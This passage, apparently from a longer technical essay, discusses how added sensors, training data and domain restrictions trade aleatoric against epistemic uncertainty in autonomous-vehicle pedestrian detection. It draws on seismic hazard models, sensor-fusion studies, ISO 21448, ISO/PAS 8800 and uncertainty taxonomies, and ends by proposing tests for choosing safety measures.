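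The variance between sites becomes epistemic uncertainty, because at a site without recordings nobody knows whether the ground amplifies shaking more or less than average. *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (Lavrentiadis and Abrahamson, 2021) reports that far from recording stations and past earthquakes, the smaller aleatory variability came with greater epistemic uncertainty. Recordings at the site reduce this uncertainty, whereas more recordings from elsewhere would not have reduced the scatter in the pooled model.

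The change matters most for rare, very strong shaking. A hazard curve shows how often the shaking at a site exceeds each level, and the aleatory variability controls how steeply the curve falls. Suppose a certain kind of earthquake happens once a century and produces a median acceleration of 0.2 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. If the logarithm of the shaking follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that one such earthquake exceeds a level $a$ is

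$$P(\text{shaking} > a) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(a / 0.2)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table starts from $\sigma = 0.7$ and removes 30 percent of the variance, which leaves $\sigma \approx 0.59$. In the last row, the site amplifies shaking by one standard deviation more than average, which raises the median by 47 percent.

| Model | Exceeds 0.4 g | Exceeds 1 g |
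|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Once in 620 years | Once in 9,300 years |
| Known site, average amplification | Once in 850 years | Once in 33,000 years |
| Known site, strong amplification | Once in 340 years | Once in 5,500 years |

At an average site, removing the variance between sites lowers the predicted frequency of shaking above 0.4 g by about a quarter and of shaking above 1 g by more than two thirds. At the site with strong amplification, both frequencies are higher than the pooled model predicts. An engineer who doesn't know the type of site has to average over the possible types, which in this example gives exactly the pooled result. Using the smaller variance without measuring the site would therefore underestimate the risk at some sites.

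A car manufacturer faces the same problem if it measures a miss rate of 20 percent in fog across many roads and then restricts its service to one of them. Differences in lighting and road surface no longer count as noise, but the rate on the chosen road could be 10 percent or 40 percent, and the manufacturer would need recordings from that road to find out. The restriction also leaves less relevant data. Regional earthquake models have the same weakness, which the Californian model partly avoids by starting from a pooled model and changing it only where local recordings support doing so. The manufacturer could begin with the pooled 20 percent and adjust it as recordings from its road accumulate.

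## How added sensors turn noise into missing knowledge

A model of one site contains less noise than a pooled model, but engineers need recordings from that site to use it safely. Similarly, when engineers add a sensor to a car, they have to train the detection network on the new readings. Until the network is trained, epistemic uncertainty replaces some of the noise that the sensor removes.

### A sensor with unknown polarity

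Young gives the smallest exact example as a bare formula. To picture it, suppose a pedestrian is on the road in half of all scenes, so $Y$ is 1 (present) or 0 (absent) with equal probability. The car has a new sensor with a single lamp. The factory makes equal numbers of two versions, one that lights up for a person and one that lights up for an empty road, and nobody recorded which version this car has. If the polarity $J$ is 0 for the "person" version and 1 for the "empty road" version, the state of the lamp is

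$$Z = J \oplus Y,$$

where $\oplus$ (exclusive or, XOR) equals 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The table shows the uncertainty about the pedestrian, in bits.

| | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | $H(Y) = 1$ | $H(Y \mid J) = 1$ | $I(J;Y) = 0$ |
| Sensor, polarity unknown | $H(Y \mid Z) = 1$ | $H(Y \mid J,Z) = 0$ | $I(J;Y \mid Z) = 1$ |
| Sensor, polarity known | 0 | 0 | 0 |

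Without the sensor, the road is equally likely to be empty or to have a person on it, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the lamp's polarity wouldn't help, because nobody can see the lamp, so the whole bit is noise. With the sensor, the uncertainty is still 1 bit, because a lit lamp is equally likely to mean a person or an empty road. But someone who knew the polarity could tell which it meant, so the whole bit is now epistemic. An engineer can remove it by looking at the lamp once while a colleague stands in front of the car.

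Young also derives an exact expression for how much an observation reduces the epistemic part. Here it is

$$I(J;Z) - I(J;Z \mid Y) = 0 - 1 = -1 \text{ bit}.$$

We can't learn anything about the lamp's polarity from the lamp alone, but we can determine it exactly if we also know the right answer. The reduction is negative, so the epistemic part grows by 1 bit.

A more realistic lamp might be right only nine times in ten for someone who knows its polarity. The initial bit then splits into 0.47 bits of noise and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty, as it did for the noisy two-button machine. One labelled trial reduces the epistemic part to 0.21 bits on average, and three trials reduce it to 0.06. The noise stays at 0.47 bits, less than half of what it was without the sensor.

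The sensor doesn't increase the total uncertainty in either version. This holds on average for any learner that uses its evidence perfectly, so such a learner's epistemic uncertainty can grow by no more than the noise shrinks. The detectors that did worse with a covered camera show that a real network has no such guarantee.

### More inputs, more to learn

Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that extra features make a model harder to learn. This applies even more to most sensors, because the model has to learn much more about them than a polarity. *JUCAL* adds that epistemic uncertainty is most likely to rise when the new features are not very useful. A useless sensor therefore wastes money and can also increase epistemic uncertainty, since the network needs examples to learn that it can ignore the readings.

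Hoarau and colleagues derive an approximation for how quickly training data reduce the epistemic part:

$$\mathrm{EU} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Theta_i)}{p_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, and $\mathrm{Var}(\Theta_i)$ is the variance of the learner's estimate of it. If this variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, so does the epistemic uncertainty. For a learner that estimates how often a pedestrian appears from the fraction of $n$ independent frames that contain one, the variance is $p(1-p)/n$. The formula then reduces to $1/(2n)$ nats, or about $0.72/n$ bits, which is about 0.007 bits after a hundred frames.

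However, the hundred frames must all show the same situation. Five two-valued conditions, such as day or night and fog or clear air, make 32 combinations. Ten make 1,024, and twenty make over a million. If 100,000 frames are spread evenly over 32 combinations, a learner that treats each combination separately has about 0.0002 bits of epistemic uncertainty. With 1,024 combinations it has about 0.007 bits, which is more than the 0.006 bits of noise in the earlier motorway example. An eleventh condition would double that figure, so it would be worth including only if it removed at least another 0.007 bits of noise.

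Neural networks need fewer examples than this because they don't treat each combination separately. A network that has learned what people look like at night and what rain does to an image can often recognise a person on a rainy night. Engineers can also supply knowledge directly, for instance by writing the lamp's polarity into the software. *JUCAL* notes that better modelling assumptions reduce epistemic uncertainty without affecting the noise.

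But sharing between combinations fails when conditions interact. A person stands out in a thermal image on a cold night but may be invisible against asphalt at body temperature, and a network cannot learn this from thermal images of cold nights and ordinary images of hot days. A manufacturer's archive of camera recordings is of limited help because it contains no thermal images, so $n$ starts again from zero for the relation between the new sensor and the answer.

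### Rare conditions

Real conditions are also far from equally common. Young analyses this with the noisy two-button machine, in which only the right button gives clues to the secret face. Suppose each training example comes from the right button with a small probability $\eta$. If $c$ is the initial epistemic uncertainty and $\varepsilon$ is the right button's error rate, here 0.1, Young proves that

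$$\mathrm{EU}(n) \ge \frac{c}{4} \quad \text{whenever} \quad n\,\eta\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

In other words, $n$ examples teach almost nothing about a condition unless its share of the data is at least about $1/n$.

If a condition occurs in one frame in a million, a dataset of 100,000 frames will contain 0.1 relevant frames on average and has a 90 percent chance of containing none. In terms of the machine example, those 100,000 frames reduce the epistemic uncertainty only from 0.53 to 0.50 bits on average. A million frames would still leave 0.30 bits, while three deliberate presses of the right button leave 0.06.

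Engineers can do the equivalent of pressing the right button for a car by staging the condition, for instance by placing a dummy in artificial fog on a test track. A hundred staged recordings supply as many examples as 100 million ordinary frames would on average. The actual advantage is even greater, because Young's result assumes independent examples, and consecutive video frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames per second, 100,000 frames cover less than an hour of driving.

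A condition this rare in a dataset would still appear in about 36 frames an hour across a fleet of a thousand cars that each process ten frames per second.

Engineers can only stage conditions they have thought of, and artificial fog may differ from real fog in ways that affect a network's output. Staged recordings also misrepresent how often things happen. If half of them contain a pedestrian, a network trained on them may predict a pedestrian in half of all foggy scenes, so engineers have to correct its probabilities with frequencies from ordinary driving.

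### Drift and conflict

Polarity is fixed at the factory, but the alignment between a lidar and a camera can change later. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) explains that engineers usually estimate this alignment once and treat it as constant, although vibration, temperature changes, and mounting tolerances cause it to drift. A half-degree rotation shifts a lidar point at a distance of 50 m by 44 cm, about the width of a pedestrian. This drift brings back the epistemic uncertainty that calibration had removed, usually without anyone noticing.

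One remedy is to let the car correct the alignment from its own images and lidar scans. But a wrong correction would make a good alignment worse, so *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* studies a module that applies a correction only when its confidence in that correction is high enough. Safety then depends on whether that confidence is reliable.

*FlowCalib* (2026) compares detectors under the same relative misalignment and finds that most of the performance loss from drift occurs when the lidar has moved, with little loss when the camera has. It attributes this to the lidar being the main source of information about where objects are. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) lists synchronisation as another problem that comes with sensor fusion. In a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, a delay of 50 milliseconds between two sensors puts their measurements of a stationary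 pedestrian 1.4 m apart.

Even well-aligned sensors disagree, and the network has to learn which one to trust. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 objects in three driving datasets. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8 percent of traffic cones, but only 2.9 percent of trucks. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 m, a range in which designers usually rely on lidar, and lidar was more dominant behind the car than in front of it. How much to trust each sensor therefore depends on the combination of object type, distance and direction, which again multiplies what the network has to learn.

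Cao and colleagues object that existing detectors store their trust in each sensor in learned weights that nobody can audit. When they gave four such detectors an explicit map of sensor reliability, average precision rose by up to 1.3 points. The gain is modest, but the map may be worth more to a safety case than this gain suggests, because engineers can inspect it.

The covered camera lowered detection scores, and *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that a corrupted input can also do more harm than a missing one when a network labels whole scenes. In that task, sensor failures and calibration drift reduced the performance of leading methods by 5 to 16 percentage points. A network that estimated each input's reliability and gave doubtful images less weight lost only 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for an earlier method.

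### Losing a sensor on the road

The most severe failures occur when a detector depends on its easiest input. The widely used detector BEVFusion converts camera and lidar data into a common bird's-eye view. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *LiteFusion* that without lidar its score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and size, fell from 71.4 to 7.1 percent, far below the scores of detectors that never had lidar. They reason that such detectors rely on the direct distance measurements from lidar and make too little use of details in the images. Their own detector, LiteFusion, adds lidar as a supplement to a camera-only design, and it scored 46.6 percent without lidar.

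LiteFusion's result shows that camera images contain enough information for a score of at least 46.6, so about 40 of the 64 points BEVFusion lost were due to ignorance. The rest could be due to noise, ignorance or both. This split is rough because the networks differ, but most of the loss did not come from a lack of information in the images.

Shorter interruptions also harm detection. In *ModalPatch*, Li, Ma and Li (2026) tested four detectors while deleting camera and lidar inputs at random and independently of each other. The table gives average precision over all object classes. The last column shows results with their module, ModalPatch, which fills gaps with predictions from the previous six frames.

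| Detector | Complete inputs | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 50% deleted, with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 | 48.9 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 | 43.3 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 | 42.9 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 | 45.4 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

UniBEV is the weakest detector when inputs are complete and the strongest when 30 or 50 percent are missing, so a ranking based on complete inputs is a poor guide to which detector is safest. At 50 percent, a quarter of the frames have neither input, and no detector that uses only the current frame can detect anything in them. Memory of earlier frames recovers part of the loss, but it cannot reveal a pedestrian who steps onto the road while both inputs are missing.

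Sensor failures are rare, but engineers can easily simulate them by deleting one sensor's data from some of the training examples. *MambaFusion* (2026) did this with a probability of 15 percent, and the resulting detector kept 85 percent of its average precision without cameras and 67 percent without lidar. *MambaFusion* concludes that this preserves "essential safety margins", which goes beyond the evidence, because an average over many kinds of object doesn't show whether the car would still detect a pedestrian in time to brake. Adding sensors also increases the number of cases, since two sensors can leave three usable combinations and four can leave fifteen.

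Adding a sensor can make a car more or less dependable, depending on how the software uses it. *CrossRay3D* (2025) reports that the detector SparseFusion needs both camera and lidar to function, and that TransFusion fails without lidar. Suppose each sensor is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the other. A detector that needs both is then unavailable about 0.2 percent of the time, twice as often as one with a single sensor, while a detector that can run on either is unavailable 0.0001 percent of the time.

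A partial failure can be harder to recognise. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) simulated one by deleting half of the lidar points on each object, as might happen with poorly reflective surfaces. The lidar would still appear to work, so a check for a missing signal would not detect the problem.

### Whether uncertainty estimates reveal the remedy

Adding a sensor reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty. Ideally, the network's own estimates of the two would show whether to add a sensor or collect more data. *JUCAL*, like Hoarau and colleagues, proposes acting on the larger estimate, provided there are good candidates for new features.

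That proviso is essential, because an estimate calculated from camera images cannot show what an absent sensor would reveal. Suppose the network correctly estimates 0.47 bits of noise for a foggy frame. That is the most any added sensor could remove. A thermal camera might remove most of it and a second ordinary camera almost none, but the estimate would be 0.47 bits in both cases.

The estimates can also be badly wrong. A common method is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Young tested this on the noisy two-button machine, using groups of eight small networks that had no examples from the right button to consult when making a prediction. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, but the networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after ten training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000. Training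 had taught every network that the best forecast was fifty-fifty, so their forecasts were nearly identical even though none of them knew how the right button behaved.

Young also analyses linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. The training data leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and these keep their random starting values. Doubling the spread of the starting values quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the training data provide the same information. *JUCAL* lists batch size, learning rate and several other training settings that affect disagreement between models, and notes that engineers usually choose them for other reasons.

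Such an error could lead engineers to choose the wrong remedy. In Young's experiment, the fully trained networks would attribute nearly the whole bit to noise. Under the rule that Hoarau and colleagues use, engineers would then add a new sensor. With the true figures, 0.53 bits epistemic and 0.47 aleatoric, they would instead collect examples from the right button.

Yet the rule worked reasonably well in practice. Across three datasets, Hoarau and colleagues found that more training examples reduced rejections for epistemic uncertainty, and more kinds of input reduced rejections for aleatoric uncertainty. Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, were among the best methods they tried. *JUCAL* also reports that more training data reduced the estimated epistemic uncertainty of its larger ensembles in each of six text-classification tasks, but describes the estimates as noisy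 and hard to compare between datasets.

These results are compatible with Young's. Hoarau and colleagues assumed that examples similar to each difficult case were available, whereas Young's networks had none. They also ordered the inputs in advance from cheap to expensive, assuming that the expensive ones would be more decisive. The estimates indicated when to move on to the next input, but the researchers had already chosen an order in which that input was likely to help. The method also performed poorly when the underlying classifier was weak.

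*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that a standard epistemic estimate can be a poor measure of how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, yet a good guide to which training example to label next. The paper explains that the estimate follows short-term changes in the model more closely than long-term improvements in its predictions. Choosing a sensor for the life of a car requires much more than the short-term information needed to choose the next image to label.

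To find out what a thermal camera would add, engineers have to mount one on a test car and record the same scenes with it and the existing camera. A small trial will tend to underestimate the benefit, because a network trained on only a few thousand thermal images will not yet have learned to use them well. If the network's error rate is still falling as engineers add recordings, it is too early to reject the sensor.

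## Which measures standards and safety taxonomies assign to uncertainty

Engineers who know what a thermal camera would add still have to justify their choice of measure in a safety case, and they will look to the standards for support. A common rule of thumb in machine learning is to tolerate noise and remedy ignorance with data, but the safety standards for road vehicles organise their measures differently.

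### Measures in ISO 21448

ISO groups the measures in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 under four headings: system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority, and addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard's 2019 predecessor, which ISO has since withdrawn, uses nearly the same four groups and lists examples for each.

ISO's 2019 specification suggests improving the system with better sensor algorithms, more suitable or more diverse sensor technology, and a different mounting position. It also suggests that the car detect sensor disturbances and recognise when it has left its operational design domain, so that it can warn the driver and switch to a degraded mode.

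Functional restrictions limit what the system may do. If the afternoon sun blinds the camera, for example, the car continues with restricted authority and relies on radar and other sensors. If a snowstorm blinds all the sensors, the car prompts the driver to take over. The specification requires the handover to be controllable and to add no risk. In fog, a handover replaces the camera with the driver's eyes, which also depend on visible light and may not see a pedestrian either.

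These groups sort measures by what engineers change, regardless of the kind of uncertainty reduced. One group includes both new sensor technology, which can remove noise, and better algorithms, which usually remove only ignorance. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits collecting more training data, which the specification leaves to an annex on offline training. Patel and colleagues likewise summarise the measures in the standard as better sensors, additional sensors and fail-safe mechanisms such as emergency braking.

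The 2019 specification comes closest to separating noise from ignorance when it analyses triggering conditions, which it calls triggering events. It treats events that affect algorithms separately from events that affect sensors and actuators, such as bad weather, glare and poor alignment. One of its examples is a heavy woollen coat, which can affect ultrasonic sensors. But an event that affects a sensor can still lead to a failure caused by ignorance, as with the faint outline in thin fog.

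A team can accept the system's response to a triggering event without further improvement if the probability of a hazardous event is below a target and there is no scenario in which a vehicle's behaviour is systematically unacceptable. Neither condition depends on the kind of uncertainty. A network that misses every wheelchair user would seem to violate the second condition even if the car seldom meets one, and so would a camera that misses every pedestrian in dense fog.

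The specification also allows developers to justify the target with the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which weighs a risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further. Showing that the noise is irreducible for the camera isn't enough under this principle, because an affordable second sensor might reduce the risk.

ISO is revising the standard. Work began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, and ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The draft's published scope is the same as the 2022 edition's and does not indicate whether the measures will change.

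### ISO/PAS 8800 and requirements for the network

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It includes sections on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and on refining the definition of the input space, the range of inputs the component has to handle. Other sections cover architecture choice, the safety analysis of datasets, and measures during operation, including retraining. An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft lists more specific techniques, such as redundant architectures, uncertainty quantification, environment monitoring, and ways of handling inputs unlike the training data. The document arranges measures by stage of development and the techniques available at each, so it doesn't assign separate measures to noise and ignorance.

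The scope of use does affect the requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving them from several sources, including the input space definition, safety analyses of the AI system and insufficiencies found during operation. A team can therefore revise the requirements if it finds that its cars in service fail to detect people in fog.

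However, hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, which leaves it to the safety work on the whole vehicle. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already analysed the system's safety and formulated its requirements. Werling and colleagues criticise a related assumption, that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They argue that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems such as BMW's.

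The order of these steps matters because an error rate assigned to the network may be impossible to achieve with the chosen sensors. Suppose the vehicle-level analysis allows the network to miss 1 percent of pedestrians. A tenth of all encounters happen in fog, where even an ideal predictor with the same camera would miss 15 percent at the highest false-alarm rate that the planner can accept. The network will then miss at least

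$$0.1 \times 15\% = 1.5\%$$

of pedestrians, even if it never misses one in clear air. No amount of training can meet the requirement. The AI team has to go back to the vehicle team and ask for another sensor, a narrower domain or a plan that needs less from perception, such as driving more slowly. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves room for this, since it describes an iterative approach to reducing risk and has a section on interactions with system-level safety work. But a team that treats the allocated error rate and the camera as fixed may spend a long time collecting data that cannot help.

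### Prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting

Gansch and Adee classify both the uncertainties and the measures against them. Besides aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, they include ontological uncertainty, which is complete ignorance of something relevant that the model leaves out. In their example of a universe with two planets, this is an unknown third planet whose gravity pulls the other two off their predicted orbits.

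For a perception component, ontological uncertainty could concern a kind of object that the developers never considered. For example, the uncertainty is ontological if nobody on the team has thought of wheelchair users, and epistemic if the team knows they exist but has few pictures of them. Both count as ignorance in the sense used here. Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between the two is blurred and suggest judging by how surprising a new observation is.

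The four kinds of measure against uncertainty are adapted from an established taxonomy of dependable computing by Jean-Claude Laprie and others, which applies them to faults. Uncertainty prevention avoids uncertainty, for example with a simpler architecture or a restricted operational design domain. Uncertainty removal finds and reduces it, through safety analysis during development and through field observation and updates after release. Uncertainty tolerance keeps the system safe despite uncertainty, for example with redundant architectures, such as sensors with overlapping fields of view, or with networks that estimate their own epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains, which helps the manufacturer decide whether to release the product.

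Gansch and Adee generally put prevention first because it makes further measures unnecessary. For the car in the fog, they would consider keeping it out of fog before working out how to cope with the misses. They expect that prevention and removal won't be enough in an unpredictable environment, so the system also needs tolerance. Tolerance hardly helps against ontological uncertainty, though, because designers can only build in what they know. For this kind of uncertainty they prefer removal during use, in which the manufacturer watches for surprises on the road and updates the system.

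In the rule of thumb, "tolerating" noise means only limiting the harm from errors. Overlapping sensors can do more. If a thermal camera shows a pedestrian that the ordinary camera missed, the car as a whole has less noise, although the ordinary camera has as much as before. Adding the thermal camera therefore counts as tolerating noise if the baseline is the ordinary camera alone, and as reducing it if the baseline is the whole sensor suite.

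Gansch and Adee illustrate removal with a safety analysis of a camera and a classifier, in the form of a Bayesian network. The developers expect only cars and pedestrians but allow for other objects. Cars make up 60 percent of the objects encountered, pedestrians 30 percent and unknown objects 10 percent. The classifier fails to report 4.5 percent of cars and pedestrians and 70 percent of unknown objects. The probability that an unreported object is of an unknown kind is therefore

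$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.045 + 0.3 \times 0.045 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

The probabilities for unknown objects add up to only 0.9. If the missing 0.1 also belongs to unreported objects, the result is 0.66. Unknown objects are the rarest group, but they account for most of the objects the classifier fails to report, so better pictures of cars and pedestrians would address only about a third of these failures.

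This example does assign measures by type of uncertainty. Engineers reduce epistemic uncertainty by observing more and refining the existing perception models, and ontological uncertainty by analysing the domain more thoroughly and extending the models. Aleatory uncertainty, which in the example is the mix of cars, pedestrians and other objects on the road, gets no measure of its own and has little to do with the camera. A pedestrian hidden by fog would be among the 4.5 percent whom the classifier does not report, together with pedestrians it missed because of poor training. By adding the weather to the network, engineers could find out how many of these misses happen in fog, but not how many of those an ideal predictor would avoid.

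In their later work on lidar, Adee and colleagues show that the causes worth analysing depend on the sensor and the domain. An expert studying a radar's false alarms on a motorway might examine steel bridges and tin cans, while one studying a lidar's position errors in a city might examine factors such as weather, exhaust gases and reflections. They note that the 2019 specification lists such factors but gives no concrete method for modelling them.

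### Classifying uncertainty by its source

Other taxonomies classify uncertainty by where it arises. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, distinguish uncertainty in the environment, in the observations and in the technical system. City traffic is complex and unpredictable, sensors have signal noise and limited resolution and field of view, and the software interprets the sensor data with imperfect models. The missed detection in the fog could involve all three kinds of uncertainty.

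Their main concern is how confident engineers can be in the argument that a system is safe. For this they adopt a scale from Dow (2012), of which they use four levels. The earlier statement that one foggy frame in ten contains a pedestrian can illustrate them:

| Level | Uncertainty about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random outcome with known probabilities | Whether this foggy frame contains a pedestrian |
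| 2 | The probability itself | Ten of 100 independent frames contained one, so the true share could be roughly 5 to 18 percent |
| 3 | The completeness of the evidence | All 100 frames came from one road |
| 4 | The structure of the system | Nobody knows which conditions affect the share |

More recordings help reduce uncertainty at level 2, and recordings from other roads help at level 3. At level 4, Burton and Herd consider reliable numbers impossible and rely mainly on qualitative judgement. Level 1 is uncertainty "inherent in reality", and they call the limitations of sensors "inevitable". Both phrases suggest that engineers cannot control the noise, although engineers choose the sensors.

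The word "observations" can also mislead. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* uses it for the training and test data, while Burton and Herd use it for what the sensors record on the road. An engineer who reads "uncertainty in the observations" in a safety case could conclude that the car needs more data when it needs a better sensor, or the reverse.

Two older classifications treat sensors and scope of use as distinct factors in uncertainty. Czarnecki and Salay include sensor properties and the operational domain among the factors that influence perceptual uncertainty. Kläs and Vollmer (2018), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning Applications*, distinguish model fit, data quality and scope compliance. Fog that degrades the camera's images falls under data quality. If the developers tested the component only in clear air, driving in fog also falls under scope compliance.

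Classifying uncertainty by source helps in choosing measures if similar sources respond to similar remedies. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier taxonomy, co-authored by Perez-Palacin, that groups similar sources for this purpose. "Sensor noise" may be too broad a group for this, since coarse resolution and dense fog need different remedies.

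### How far the texts support the rule of thumb

The table compares the measures that the standards and the two most detailed taxonomies assign to noise and ignorance.

| Source | Categories | Measure for noise | Measure for ignorance | Are sensors and domain fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 and its 2019 forerunner (ISO) | What engineers change: system, function, authority, misuse | None specific to noise | None specific to ignorance | No, engineers can change both |
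| ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO) | Stage of development and technique | None specific to noise | None specific to ignorance, though it covers datasets and retraining | Partly: engineers can refine the input space, but vehicle-level requirements come first |
| Gansch and Adee | Aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty; four kinds of measure | None specific to noise | More observation and better models; for ontological uncertainty, domain analysis and extended models | No, they restrict the domain and overlap sensors |
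| Burton and Herd | Environment, observations and technical system; levels of uncertainty | Express it as a probability | Stronger evidence, updated after release | Sensor limitations are "inevitable" |

None of these texts supports the first half of the rule, that engineers should simply tolerate noise. Burton and Herd come closest, since they treat some randomness as inherent and sensor limitations as inevitable, but they are discussing how to argue for safety and do not advise against better sensors. Gansch and Adee call aleatory uncertainty irreducible only for a given probabilistic model and recommend prevention before tolerance.

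The second half has more support. Gansch and Adee recommend further observation for epistemic uncertainty, and ISO/PAS 8800 devotes a section to data, but neither makes data the only remedy. Gansch and Adee also recommend better models, and they count the use of networks that output their own epistemic uncertainty as a form of tolerance, so tolerance can address epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty.

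The degraded modes and handovers in ISO's 2019 specification are ways to cope with a sensor that cannot see, but they only partly support the rule. The specification offers them for any performance limitation, including one caused by poor training, and lists them alongside better and more diverse sensors. The complete rule comes from the usual machine-learning definitions, not from the safety standards. An engineer who cites ISO 21448 to justify tolerating noise would have to explain why the measures that change the sensors or the domain do not apply.

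## Assigning measures when sensors and domain can still change

The safety standards allow engineers to change the sensors or the domain, but they don't explain how to recognise the failures that require one of these changes. The procedure below synthesises the arguments and experiments described so far, and no standard prescribes it. For each failure cause at the bottom of the fault tree, engineers record the baseline, run four tests and choose a measure.

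### Recording the baseline

Engineers record the sensor suite, the domain and the prediction task as the baseline because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on the model class and the features (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026).

For the car in the fog, a sufficient entry might be "one front camera, 1,920 pixels wide, reduced to 640 before detection; single frames; all public roads in any weather, up to 100 km/h; is there a pedestrian within 100 m?" The entry should also state the acquisition class, such as "further recordings from the existing fleet". Each item is a reversible design decision, including the reduction to 640 pixels, which engineers might forget they had made if the entry left it out.

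The four tests answer these questions:

- **Same inputs:** Would a careful human or an ideal predictor also make the error with the same recorded inputs?
- **More data:** Does the error become rarer with more training data of the same kind?
- **Added sensor:** Does it become rarer with a sensor from a reference vehicle, a test car that carries sensors the product lacks?
- **Clustering:** Do the errors cluster in one attribute of the operational design domain?

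### Same inputs

Engineers don't have an ideal predictor, so they start by measuring how well people perform. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) had experts mark pedestrians in single frames because most detectors of the time also worked on single frames. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) used a similar protocol for pairs of colour and thermal images. The annotators saw the pairs in random order and checked both images, since a pedestrian may be invisible in one of them. At about one false alarm per 50 images, the best detectors missed eight times as many pedestrians as the annotators did. The protocol is still useful, although those detectors are long out of date.

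If people reliably find the pedestrian in the image, it contains enough information and the failure is ignorance-driven. If they don't, the result is inconclusive, because a network can use differences in pixel values that are too small for people to see. Engineers should then try the strongest detector available, even if it is too slow for a car.

The annotators also need to see empty frames, or they could score well by guessing. Suppose engineers mix 100 foggy frames in which the network missed a pedestrian with 900 empty foggy frames. The annotators mark a person in 33 of the 100 and in 27 of the 900. Their false alarm rate on empty frames is 3 percent, so about 30 of the 33 detections are genuine. Roughly 30 of the network's 100 misses are therefore ignorance-driven, while the other 70 are either noise-driven or too subtle for people. "Fog" then covers two failure causes that need different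 measures.

A related method estimates the Bayes error directly. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) starts from the probability $c_i$ that image $i$ belongs to one of two classes, such as "pedestrian", and averages the smaller of the two class probabilities:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(c_i,\, 1-c_i).$$

This requires no trained model, and it is correct on average if the probabilities are exact. Votes from a few annotators only approximate them. For example, if an image is undecidable and three annotators guess independently, all three agree a quarter of the time, and the formula gives 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. The paper derives a correction for noisy probabilities.

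Estimates can also be too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows a case where the estimated Bayes error exceeds the test error of a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network. No predictor can beat the true Bayes error on average, so the estimate was almost certainly too high. An engineer who relied on it would attribute to noise some errors that an existing network already avoids.

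### More data

For this test, engineers train the same network on growing shares of their data and measure its miss rate on a fixed set of recordings. Suppose it misses 16 percent of pedestrians in fog after 25,000 images, 13 percent after 50,000, 11.5 percent after 100,000 and 10.75 percent after 200,000. Each doubling brings half the improvement of the one before, so the miss rate is approaching about 10 percent, and more data of this kind could lower it by less than one further percentage point.

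Detecting such small differences requires a large test set. With 400 foggy encounters, chance typically shifts each of the later figures by about 1.6 points, which is more than the last improvement of 0.75 points. Several thousand encounters would be enough to see the trend.

A flat curve doesn't prove that the remaining errors are noise. The extra images may contain nothing relevant, like the motorway recordings without wheelchair users, the network may be too simple, or the labels may be wrong. Engineers can check these explanations by adding recordings of the missing cases, training a larger network and inspecting a sample of labels.

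A falling curve can also be misleading if the training and test images come from the same drives, because the network may learn to recognise the street corner where a pedestrian stood rather than the pedestrian. Engineers avoid this by keeping all recordings from one drive, and preferably from one place, in the same set.

### Added sensor

The reference vehicle records the same scenes with the product's sensors and the additional one. Engineers then train one detector with the additional input and one without it, and compare their misses at the same rate of false alarms.

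A detector with more inputs usually has a larger network, which could explain some of the improvement. A useful control is to train the larger network with thermal images from the wrong scenes. This control network is the same size but receives no relevant information from the thermal images, so any advantage of the correctly paired images must come from their content.

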